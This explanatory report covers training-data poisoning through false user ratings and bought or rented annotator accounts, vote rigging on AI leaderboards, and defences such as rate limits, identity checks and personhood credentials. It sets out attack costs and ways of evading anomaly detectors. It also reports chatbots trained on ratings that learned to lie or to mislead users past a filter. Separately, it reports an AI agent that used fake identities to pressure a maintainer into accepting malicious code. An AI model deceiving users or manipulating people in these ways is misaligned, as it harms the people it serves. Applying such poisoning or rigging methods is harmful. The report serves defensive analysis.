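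The alternative is to check the reply instead of the person. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried four versions of the filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline ones that passed.

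Adding standard safety data did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on public tests of flattery and toxic language. A reviewer looking for this kind of harm has to examine conversations like those in training, which usually only the developer has.

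The same filters might work better against the attack that Hilel and colleagues describe. In their examples, the attacker's prompt contained the false statement or asked for the insecure code, a sign that a sincere user's conversation lacks. Someone reading the whole conversation could therefore see where the statement or code came from.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 shows that users' ratings can affect a chatbot in public use. OpenAI attributes the model's flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable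 answers and probably amplified the problem.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the change came from ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter account from the same week, attributes the change to too much attention to short-term feedback. 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

Ratings also influenced the decision to launch. The trial before release measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, users' choices between answers, and how much they used the model. If users tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will probably do well in such a trial. The trial was therefore a poor check on a model trained on the same kind of approval.

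Neither account mentions false or coordinated ratings, so the episode is not evidence of an attack. It also does not support the first premise, that a small number of false contributions can do harm, because the ratings may have reflected what many users sincerely liked. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for flattery before launch and let more users try models early, but its remedies did not include restricting who may rate.

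The episode also suggests that a commercial chatbot may be easier to push towards some behaviours than others. OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's own answers, so ratings can reinforce only what the model already produces, as with a corrupted reward model. Chatbots sometimes flatter people unprompted, but almost never describe an invented animal. Hilel and colleagues trained the chatbot directly on the attacker's conversations, which avoided this limit, so their results for false facts may not carry over to a process like OpenAI's.

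### What developers disclose about ratings

The published rules deal mainly with privacy, such as when a company may train on a user's conversation. They contain little about how the company decides whether to trust a rating.

All three companies compared here may use ratings from personal accounts. In the August 2026 version of the FAQ for its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google says that even when users have turned off the setting that saves their chats, it may use any feedback they send, along with up to 24 hours of their chats, to improve its models. Google says specially trained teams review the feedback to identify and address problems that users raise, but does not say whether they also look for dishonest ratings.

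OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts by default, but organizations that use its models through the API, its service for software developers, can choose to share feedback. They see a feedback button on OpenAI's testing page only if the relevant setting is on. Anthropic does not normally train on business conversations either, but may do so if a user rates a reply. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn ratings off for all its members.

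| Accounts | May the company train on a rated conversation? | Is the rating separated from the account? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, even if the user has opted out of training | Not stated |
| ChatGPT, business and API | Not by default; API customers can opt in | Not stated |
| Claude, personal | Yes | Yes, before use |
| Claude, business | Yes, unless the owner has turned ratings off | Yes, before use |
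| Gemini, personal | Yes, even if the user has turned off saved activity | Yes, for reviewed feedback, which Google keeps for up to three years |

OpenAI excludes business users by default because businesses want their information kept confidential. For a company worried about sabotage, the reverse would make more sense. A business customer has a contract and can usually identify the employee behind each account, while almost anyone can open a personal account.

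The filters the companies describe have other purposes. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* mentions automated tools that remove or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes filters for hate speech, adult content and spam in material from the public internet, and measures to reduce personal information. Google says more generally that it uses data to detect fraud and abuse, which might include false ratings.

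In these documents, none of the three companies describes a filter specifically for dishonest ratings. They also do not say how many ratings they train on, what share of the training data they make up, or whether they limit the number from each account. They may well have such protections but keep them secret so that attackers cannot work around them. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that private filters might already block their attack, and say they contacted major providers about it.

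The missing details greatly affect how hard an attack would be. If a company trained on every rating, someone who needed 250 false ratings in the data would have to send 250. If it picked one rating in a hundred at random, they would have to send about 25,000. If it trained on up to 20 ratings from each account, they would again have to send only 250, but from at least 13 accounts.

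## One attacker with many accounts

A limit on each account's ratings or votes does little if one person can open 100 accounts. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on public sites where almost anyone can vote on AI models.

### Why distinct identities are hard to guarantee

John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term Sybil attack, for one participant posing as many, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work without a central server. These networks often give the same task to several computers to limit the damage from a bad one. This protection fails if those computers are really one machine using several names. Douceur argued that a large network cannot rule out such an attack unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different participant.

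In his model, participants see only one another's messages, which arrive through a shared network under different identities. Every message reaches everyone, and nobody has enough computing power to break the encryption. These two assumptions make a defender's job easier than it is in reality, so the argument is stronger if the defender still fails.

Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers directly or rely on other members to vouch for them. A direct test sets a task that one machine could not do for two identities at once, such as a puzzle that needs heavy computation. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle is easy enough for a phone, an attacker whose machine is 1,000 times as fast gets 1,000 identities. The newcomers must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one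 machine to pass it under one name after another, without limit.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, q dishonest members can admit as many fake newcomers as they like. Even one attacker with a weak machine can get multiple identities admitted if honest members test newcomers at different times. The attacker splits the honest members into groups of q and shows each group a different identity, so each identity gets enough members to vouch for it. With 1,000 honest members and q set to ten, the attacker gets 100 identities.

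Douceur concludes that such a system needs nearly equal resources among participants, tests that everyone runs on all newcomers at the same time, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are faulty participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

A voting site has a central operator, but this helps only if the operator can tell which accounts share an owner. An operator who knows visitors only by their internet connections or email addresses is in much the same position as one of Douceur's participants. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, has the same weakness as any test that newcomers take at different times, because one person can solve 100 of them in a row.

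Many sites therefore rely on an outside authority to identify users, for example by letting visitors sign in with Google. Their protection then depends on how hard Google makes it to open a second account. Douceur warns that a system can lose this kind of protection when the outside organization changes how it issues identifiers.

### Why hidden names did not prevent targeted votes

Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, which should make it difficult to favour a particular model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers to test this protection. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to distinguish one model's answers from the rest. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, classifiers that only counted words were right more than 95% of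 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A company can recognize its own model even more easily, because it can record the model's answers and look for a match. Hiding the models' names is therefore least effective against that company, which also has the most to gain.

The researchers then simulated an attack offline, using about 1.7 million past votes, so the live ranking was never at risk. The simulated attacker recognized the target model with 95% accuracy, voted for or against it, and did not vote in comparisons between two other models.

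| Change in the target model's rank | False votes | Battles the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues estimate that moving a model in the rankings takes roughly a thousand votes. Of the eight possible one-place moves within the top five, six took fewer than 1,000 votes, one took 1,236, and moving the third-placed model down took 3,125. That model already had about 77,500 votes, around four times as many as the models directly above and below it.

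The attacker had to start far more battles than they voted in because the site chose the models. When it picks two of 129 models at random, a given model appears in about one battle in 65. A limit on battles therefore restricts this attacker about 65 times as much as the same limit on votes.

Chatbot Arena told the researchers that it did not know of any attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### What each defence adds to the cost

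Huang and colleagues describe the attacker's total cost with a formula:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions (votes or battles) the attack needs, and m is the number one account can take. The brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of each action and the one-time cost of building the classifiers, which the researchers put at no more than $440. On a site with no defences, one account could take every action, and the attack would cost about $440. Chatbot Arena was never this exposed, because it already had bot protection and filtered out conversations that revealed a model's name.

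| Defence | Status in January 2025 | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bot protection | In use | Raises the price of each action, because a simple script may no longer work |
| Rate limits | In use | Reduce m, so the attacker needs more accounts |
| reCAPTCHA, Google's version of a CAPTCHA | Being added | Raises the price of each action, because the attacker has to solve puzzles or pay a service to do it |
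| Login | Being added | Raises the price of an account |

Login and rate limits work much better together. With login alone, an attacker can cast every vote from one account. A rate limit alone does little if new accounts are free, because the attacker can keep switching to new ones. When both are in place, the attacker must pay for another account each time they reach the limit.

The researchers suggest basing the limit on how much honest people use the site. The 1.7 million votes came from about 477,000 users, an average of 3.5 each, so a limit of ten would probably not affect most voters. It would affect enthusiasts, who may supply a large share of the votes.

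The site could also ignore votes on reused prompts. The attacker would then have to train classifiers for each new prompt, at a cost of about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for the 45,000 battles needed to move a model from second to first. This rule would not hinder an attacker who can recognize a model another way, such as by a hidden watermark in its answers.

None of these defences stops an attacker who hires many real people to vote. Huang and colleagues say that preventing such an attack altogether would be almost impossible.

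### Looking for unusual voters and unusual votes

An operator can also look for accounts that vote strangely. Huang and colleagues calculate how probable an account's choices would be for an honest user, then compare that probability with those of many simulated honest users. The test flags the account if fewer than 1% of the simulated users make choices at least as improbable. By design, it also flags about 1% of honest users, which would be about 4,800 of the 477,000.

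The test caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking in these battles. The researchers therefore tried publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger errors made attackers easier to catch but also made the published ranking less accurate.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested three defences on simulated attacks. One defence suspended accounts that gave the same response many times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who always abstained when the target model was absent, even when it allowed 100 repetitions before suspending an account. But an attacker can avoid it by varying their responses.

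Another defence, Huang and colleagues' test for unusual voters, detected some attacks. But when one attacker mixed in ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

The last defence examined individual votes rather than accounts, which should make it more useful against someone with many accounts. It discarded votes for models that were unlikely to win, judging by past scores. The loosest version discarded votes for models with less than a 10% chance of winning, and the two most effective attacks still raised the target by ten and nine places. The strictest version set the threshold at 30%, and the same attacks still raised the target by six and seven places.

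This kind of filtering has no effect on battles between nearly equal models, because neither result is surprising, even though their order is the easiest to reverse. It also removes honest votes. If a quarter of voters sincerely prefer the weaker of two models, the strictest filter discards all of their votes, and the stronger model appears to win every battle.

3D Arena, a smaller voting site, began requiring voters to log in but still found some users trying to skew votes against certain models, according to *Preventing cheating*, a notice by dylanebert on the site's discussion page. The site excluded some users from the count.

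### What Arena requires of voters in 2026

Under the February 2026 *Terms of Use Agreement* of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users must be adults, may have only one account at a time and may not share it. The terms also forbid automated access, false or excessive votes, and paying or accepting money for votes. Banned users may not return.

Arena's rules forbid a person from opening two accounts, but its published checks would not stop someone with two permanent email addresses from doing so. To open an account, a visitor needs a Google account or an email address, and Arena rejects temporary addresses. Visitors can also use part of the site without logging in, but with lower rate limits. The voting instructions in Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in September 2026, do not include a login step or explain whether votes from logged-out visitors count towards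 the ranking.

Arena limits how often people can use each model and how often they can chat overall, partly to prevent automated use. These limits reset after a time, so they slow an attacker down but don't cap the attacker's total use. Arena tells visitors in its *FAQ* that they may vote as many times as they like, but that only votes cast while the models' names are hidden affect the ranking.

The scores of new models may be the easiest to manipulate. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model can join the leaderboard once its score is stable and it has at least 1,000 votes, so an attacker would have fewer honest votes to outweigh. The site may also show new models more often, which would shorten the attacker's wait for the target to appear. Arena may have further checks that it keeps private.

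### The price of 1,000 votes

The price of an account matters because an attacker may need many of them. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an attacker needs 1,000 false votes and the site accepts ten votes from each account over its lifetime, so the attacker needs 100 accounts. If the site instead limits each account to ten battles, and the target appears in one battle in 65, the attacker needs 65,000 battles and therefore 6,500 accounts.

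| What an account requires | Cost if the site limits votes | Cost if the site limits battles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: accounts are free | $0 | $0 |
| A phone number or similar, at $3 | $300 | $19,500 |
| A different living person, paid $50 | $5,000 | $325,000 |

These figures leave out the cost of the classifiers and of the attacker's time. They also depend on the limit being permanent. If each account could cast ten votes a day, four accounts could supply 1,000 votes within a month.

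A few dollars per account would deter a prankster but not a company that expects a higher rank to bring in business. Even $5,000 is a small marketing expense. An attacker who needs different people also has to keep the scheme secret. If each of 100 recruits had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so, and with 6,500 recruits a report would be practically certain.

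Small attacks avoid most of this cost. Attacking a chatbot with 250 false ratings from 13 accounts would mean paying 13 people $50 each, or $650 in total, with only a 12% chance that any of them reports it. Requiring a different person for each account therefore protects a leaderboard with thousands of votes per model better than it protects a training process that a few hundred ratings can change.

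### How personhood credentials work

A site could limit each person's accounts by checking passports, but it could then record who voted for what. A personhood credential is meant to set the same limit without creating such a record. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for using these credentials. Its authors include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

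They argue that AI makes fake identities cheaper and more convincing, so one attacker can run more of them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent under test had used fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

To get a credential, a person first shows an issuer, such as a government agency, that they are eligible and do not already have one. This involves an offline check, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document. The person then stores the credential on a device, such as a phone.

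When the person joins a voting site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site also receives a pseudonym that is always the same for that credential on that site. A simple way to produce the pseudonym is to combine a secret number on the phone with the site's name, using a calculation that nobody can reverse. If the person tries to open a second account, the site receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. It can also keep out someone it has banned without learning their name.

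The same credential produces a different pseudonym on another site. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can link the two pseudonyms, even if the issuer and both sites pool their records. The issuer knows who received a credential but not where they use it.

According to Adler and colleagues, AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the system relies on both limits. It also gives the site the kind of trusted authority that Douceur thought necessary. An attacker who uses software to invent 100 personalities still cannot use it to obtain 100 credentials.

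However, the limit applies to each issuer separately. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers and one person can qualify with all of them, that person can open five accounts. An attacker who needs 100 accounts would then have to recruit only 20 such people.

### Why the holder can still sell or lend one

A valid proof shows that an issuer gave the credential to a real person, but not that the same person is using it now. The owner could lend their phone to someone else, or open an account and hand over the password. Requiring a fingerprint or face scan for every vote would make this harder, but the owner could still take money to vote as instructed. Paid annotators who sell their accounts create a similar problem.

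The privacy protections also make such a trade harder to detect. The site does not know whose credential it is, so it cannot compare the user with a photograph. The issuer cannot see an unusual pattern of use, and two sites cannot tell that the same credential was used for suspicious votes on both.

A ban provides some deterrent to people who want to keep voting on a site, because they cannot get a new pseudonym for it from the same issuer. People who never planned to use the site lose nothing by selling their access, and they are probably the cheapest to recruit. Personhood credentials therefore make a large attack expensive, because the attacker must recruit real people instead of inventing them, but they do not prevent one.

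### Privacy and exclusion

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity lets people under oppressive governments speak without fear of punishment. They argue that a credential from a government agency need not threaten this, mainly because a properly designed system makes tracking impossible even if the agency cooperates with the websites. They add that issuers don't have to be governments or collect biometric data, such as fingerprints or eye scans.

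They also argue that the alternative could be worse, because institutions may demand people's legal identities if fake accounts overwhelm websites. They give the example of a Chinese proposal for a national system that would link online activity to legal identity.

The argument about tracking is convincing for the credential itself, but a site may still be able to identify someone from their internet address or from what they write in a prompt. People also have to trust the system before they will use it, and few can check the cryptography themselves. Adler and colleagues recognize that free expression depends on confidence in the credentials' privacy. Huang and colleagues raise a similar concern about ordinary logins, since people may use a voting site differently once they no longer feel anonymous.

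Exclusion is harder to solve. Someone without a suitable phone or the right documents may be unable to get a credential. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers that rely on different evidence, such as government documents, biometrics or social connections. This would also prevent any one issuer from controlling who can take part online. But each additional issuer may let some people obtain another account, and using social connections could bring back the weaknesses that Douceur found in vouching. Adler and colleagues also suggest building on existing documents such as digital driver's licences, which would probably be quicker but leave out people who do not drive.

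Excluding honest voters can also make a ranking easier to manipulate. Suppose a model has 20,000 honest votes and an attacker needs 1,000 false ones to change its rank. If the site starts requiring a credential and only a tenth of its honest voters have one, about 2,000 honest votes remain, and roughly 100 false votes would be enough to change the rank. At ten votes per person, the attacker needs to recruit ten people instead of 100.

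## Identity checks on paid annotators and accounts used by someone else

A company that pays annotators can demand much more proof of identity than a voting site can, because it controls the work and the wages. The second premise in the argument for gating is that checks at admission keep out most of the people who would send false contributions, and these companies' checks are its main support. But the checks mostly establish who opened an account, and someone else may be using it to submit labels.

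### What labelling companies check

AI developers often hire annotators through labelling companies. Scale AI, for example, runs a platform called Outlier, where more than 900,000 freelancers produce training data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google.

*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes how a worker opens an account. The worker enters a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, provides identity and tax information, and sets up a way to receive payment. Outlier, a labelling company, says in the 2024 version of its *Privacy Policy* (2023) that it may ask for a driving licence or other government document in certain cases. It later told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work. Outlier may also tell clients that it has confirmed a worker's identity, and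 that statement may be the only evidence an AI developer has.

Outlier uses an outside company, Persona, to compare faces. According to Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy*, its software extracts facial geometry from a selfie and from the photograph on the identity document, then compares the two. Amazon also uses Persona, and its *About Facial Data* explains that the checks are meant to determine whether the applicant is a live person whose face appears to match the document.

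A face comparison produces a similarity score, and the company has to set the threshold for passing. Raising it admits fewer lookalikes but rejects more honest people with old photographs or poor cameras. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of honest workers, it would reject 9,000 out of 900,000. If everyone took ten such checks and the errors were independent, about 86,000 would fail at least once. In practice the same people would probably fail repeatedly, so the errors would affect fewer workers, but more severely.

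Some checks continue during the work. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) describes terms that Outlier published in August 2026 for monitoring workers' screens on selected projects. The platform takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video, but only during work sessions in which the worker has turned on screen sharing.

| Check | What a pass establishes | For how long | What it leaves open |
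|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Someone can receive messages at this number | The moment of the check | Who that person is |
| Identity document | A person with this name and face probably exists | Until the document expires | Who sent the document |
| Face video matched to the document | The document's holder was probably in front of the camera | The moment of the check | Who does the work afterwards |
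| Location of the internet connection | Where the connection appears to come from | While the connection lasts | Where the worker really is |
| Repeated face checks | The same person was available each time | The moment of each check | Who works in between |
| Typing and mouse movements | The account's usual user is probably at work | The session | Whether the usual user is the owner |
| Screen recording | How the worker did the task | The recorded session | Who was at the keyboard |

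Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud, but did not explain what those signals are. A change in typing rhythm could show that an account has a new user, but could not reveal someone who had used another person's account from the first day.

### How people buy and rent accounts

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that its journalists found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists alerted it. The major labelling companies forbid the trade, and Scale AI's internal documents show that it has struggled for years with fraudulent accounts, duplicate accounts and disguised locations. Fortune (2025) reports that Uber and DoorDash drivers' accounts are traded in Facebook groups in much the same way.

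Outlier pays less in poorer countries, which gives people there a reason to work through someone else's account. They can buy an account registered in Europe or the United States, or use one whose owner takes a share of the wages. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as participants in both kinds of deal. taz had published a version of their investigation, *Ausbeutung in der Tech-Branche*, online by May 2025, so the tests predate Outlier's 2026 terms on screen monitoring.

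In one test, a reporter with a Spanish phone number met a trader with a Kenyan number who wanted to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. The trader began the application, and Outlier asked for a photo of the reporter's identity document. The reporters stopped there, so they did not learn whether the application would have succeeded. The trader claimed to get ten such accounts ready for work each day. Even if he was exaggerating, the identity check forced him to recruit a real person in Spain with a real document instead of inventing one. A personhood credential would also force traders to recruit real people.

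The reporters then tried to buy an account. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. The reporters paid the first $100 and received no account. Some sellers are defrauding buyers, so the number of Facebook groups is a poor measure of how many working accounts are sold.

For the last test, a reporter posed as a Romanian account owner and offered workers 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer, and all said they could get around the platform's location checks. One said that a Canadian owner was already paying him 50%. Another sent images of work he said he had done through an Italian account. A third claimed to manage a team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. They were all looking for work, so they had reason to exaggerate their experience. If the claim about the 40 accounts is true, Outlier was catching many impostors,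 but only after they had gained access to the platform.

Repeated face checks are a much better defence against sold accounts than against rented ones. If Outlier checked one work session in 20 at random, someone who had bought an account and could not produce its owner would have an 8% chance of getting through 50 sessions undetected. A renter could ask the owner to appear on camera for each check, and the owner would have a financial reason to agree.

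The company could also hold back an account's labels until the next successful face check. With one check in 20 sessions, the buyer would complete an average of 19 sessions before being caught, and the company could discard the labels from all of them. This would delay honest work, but it would keep false labels out of the training data even if the buyer was caught late. It would not help with a rented account whose owner kept passing the checks.

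Outlier's bonuses may encourage people to share accounts. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for the Paris-based research group DiPLab, said that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who slept for eight hours would have less than five minutes for each task, while two people taking turns on one account would have about seven. AlgorithmWatch notes that families doing online gig work sometimes share an account, with each member working when they have time.

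### Impostors who want wages and impostors who want to do damage

Neither investigation reports anyone buying an account to damage a model. The buyers AlgorithmWatch describes wanted better pay. One of the Kenyan workers said that keeping an account meant submitting good work, because poor work led to suspension. An impostor who depends on the wages may therefore be at least as careful as the account's owner.

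Someone who uses another person's account can lead a developer to wrong conclusions even when they answer in good faith. If a project needs the judgments of Canadian users, a worker in Nairobi may give thoughtful answers that do not represent Canadians. If it needs chemists, the person doing the work may lack the account owner's qualification.

A saboteur could get in the same way. An established account may come with a good record, and it wouldn't carry the saboteur's name. If the labelling company noticed the false labels, it would blame and ban the account's owner, and the saboteur could then buy another account.

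Such an attack might cost little. In the earlier example with 200 annotators, an attacker needed ten of them to control 5% of the labels. AlgorithmWatch's seller first asked for $70 per account, so ten would cost $700. The true price is uncertain because that seller never delivered, but it would have to be many times higher to deter a company or a government.

How much influence someone gains by controlling several accounts depends more on the size of the project than on the size of the platform. A person with 40 accounts would control only about 0.004% of the accounts on Outlier, which has 900,000 workers, but 20% of the labels on a 200-person project if all 40 were assigned to it. Specialist projects are probably the most exposed, because they have fewer workers and a company short of chemists has less reason to turn one away.

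A labelling company can make it harder for a group to gather on one project by assigning work at random from a large pool of workers. This works only if the workers are interchangeable. It also does not stop an impostor from reading a client's instructions or unreleased model answers, which can be valuable even to someone who labels honestly.

### Suspected North Korean workers at Mercor

A government, which has more money and patience than someone renting an account for extra wages, may already have placed workers at a labelling company. Mercor recruits lawyers, scientists, programmers and other professionals to create training data for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Multiple unnamed sources told Forbes that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of having worked for the company, using stolen credentials to get around identity checks (*Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire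 Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration*, 2026).

This anonymous account describes what employees suspected. The infiltration is unconfirmed, and the account is not evidence that anyone submitted false labels. But the suspicion is plausible, because North Korean workers have gotten past hiring checks at many other companies.

Gerut (2026), in the Fortune article *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions*, reports that a US judge sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for leading an operation that placed North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies. The article also quotes a speaker named Gordenker, who told a UN committee in January that some participants in the scheme write the résumés, others attend the interviews, and others do the work. A video interview is a poor safeguard against this, because the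 person interviewed may never do any of the work.

Gerut (2025), in *‘Anthony from Staten Island’ said he developed a chat tool for Meta*, reports that several apparent North Korean IT workers had targeted a company that sells identity verification tools. Someone who got a job there might learn how the checks work for all of its customers.

Fortune (2025) describes the wider scheme as a way to send money, access and opportunity back to the regime, and corrupting AI models is not a known aim. Another article in Fortune (2025) cites a UN estimate that the scheme has generated at least $250 million. A worker with that aim has a strong reason to do the job well, since false labels could end the income and the access. The danger is that the government could later assign a different task to workers who are already inside.

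An organized group also undermines the assumption that applicants pass or fail independently. In the earlier example, 20 dishonest people applied and the gate had an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, so the chance of ten or more getting in was below 1 in 100,000. Suppose the 20 applicants instead share one method of impersonation, which has a 10% chance of working and gets them all in if it does. The average number who get in is still two, but the chance that at least ten get in is now 10%.

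### Staff who can get around the checks

Checks on applicants do not protect a labelling company from its own employees. Multiple former Mercor employees told Forbes that the manager in charge of the company's work for Anthropic signed up his father and brother as experts and paid them bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. These details come from unnamed people, but Mercor's spokesperson confirmed that the company had recovered fraudulent bonus payments and said that no customer had lost money. The manager and Anthropic declined to comment.

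Two of Forbes's sources said the fraud was discovered because contractors had received more than Mercor billed Anthropic for several projects. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that irregular payments had been an open secret for most of 2025. Mercor had no system for daily payouts, so the accused employee often paid contractors through Venmo, a payment app, and recorded the money as special bonuses. The spokesperson said the co-founders did not know about this.

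An identity check would not have prevented this fraud, because the brother and father could presumably prove who they were. Comparing payments with bills was a better test. Similar comparisons might reveal other problems, such as an account whose earnings imply more than 24 hours of work in a day, but they would not detect a saboteur who billed honestly for false labels.

An employee with access to the finished dataset could damage a model without admitting a dishonest annotator, by changing labels after honest annotators had submitted them. Choosing the most influential labels, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did, would reduce the number of changes needed. A labelling company could also do this as a matter of policy, perhaps because a client's rival had paid it. Identity checks would not reveal the tampering, because the labels would still come from accounts whose real owners had passed every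 check.

A developer can reduce this risk by collecting the labels on its own system, so that the labelling company supplies workers but never handles the dataset. Many of Mercor's customers already work this way, according to the company's statement about a security breach (Mercor, 2026). The developer could also buy labels for some of the same comparisons from two companies and investigate large differences between them. This costs more, and ordinary disagreement between annotators could hide a small amount of tampering.

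### Stolen identity records

A company's records become more useful to an impostor as it collects more documents and face videos. In late March 2026, attackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI services. These versions stole login credentials from systems that installed them, and Mercor was among the companies affected.

Accounts of what the attackers took from Mercor differ. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that the breach appeared to include identity documents and recordings of workers' faces and voices. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, but Mercor did not confirm this. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) describes at least seven class-action lawsuits in which contractors allege that the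 breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputed the claims as speculative. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated.

In June, Mercor announced the results of its own investigation. It said the attack had affected the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the data fraudulently. It did not publish the number of people affected (0.1% of five million would be 5,000) or the kinds of information involved, but promised to send those details to the people affected.

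A photograph of someone's identity document and a recording of their interview provide much of the material needed to impersonate them in a later face check, and they can't change their face as they could a stolen password. Ben Colman said the breach had given criminals what they needed to make deepfakes of countless people. He heads Reality Defender, which has an interest in the subject because it sells deepfake detection. Checks for a live person are supposed to block recordings, so stolen data would not guarantee success. But it would give an impostor a real identity with a matching face, which is harder to detect than an invented one.

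The problem also affects companies that specialize in checking documents. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* that a dark-web service claimed to hold more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licence records. If the claim is true, a labelling company that accepts a picture of a licence as proof of identity is relying on something many strangers may also have.

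Labelling companies could reduce the damage from a breach by keeping less identity data. According to Centrum.cz, Outlier may keep such data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, or longer if the law requires it. If a company deleted each document right after checking it, a later breach would expose fewer people. But the company would then have to ask workers for the document again whenever it wanted to compare it with a new face video to confirm that the same person was still working.

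### The complaints against Outlier

The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* reports that the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints over Outlier's treatment of workers on 27 October 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb worked with DiPLab, Intérêt à Agir and Reversing.Works. They argue that Outlier breaks the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and want regulators to investigate and fine Scale AI.

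Some of noyb's complaints against Scale AI concern identity checks. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, noyb alleges that workers repeatedly had to send documents and face videos to Persona without an explanation. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports that noyb considers the system disproportionate, partly because Persona can also collect workers' locations, device information and credit data.

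noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers while they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that someone could use the resulting file to replay a whole work session as a video. noyb also says that trackers from Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn receive data such as workers' internet addresses and contact details. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints none received an answer.

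Scale AI rejected the claims the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company said it had told workers about its practices and obtained their consent. It described its tools as standard ways to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson said workers choose to use the screen-recording tool and activate it themselves. The company also said it does not sell workers' personal data to third parties.

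Consent is a weak defence if refusing means losing work, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely. Centrum.cz reports that Outlier's August 2026 terms instead base screen monitoring on the company's legitimate interest. This legal basis does not require consent, but the company must show that the monitoring is necessary and weigh it against workers' rights. Outlier also acknowledges in the terms that recordings may capture private messages and information about other people.

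The trade in accounts supports part of Scale AI's reply. Without checking documents and faces, the company could do little to stop someone from opening dozens of accounts under invented names, and a single check at sign-up would miss every account that changed hands later. Repeated face checks therefore have a clear purpose, even if Outlier should explain them better. Sending data to TikTok or Facebook has a much less obvious connection to identifying annotators, so a regulator could object to those trackers and still allow the face checks.

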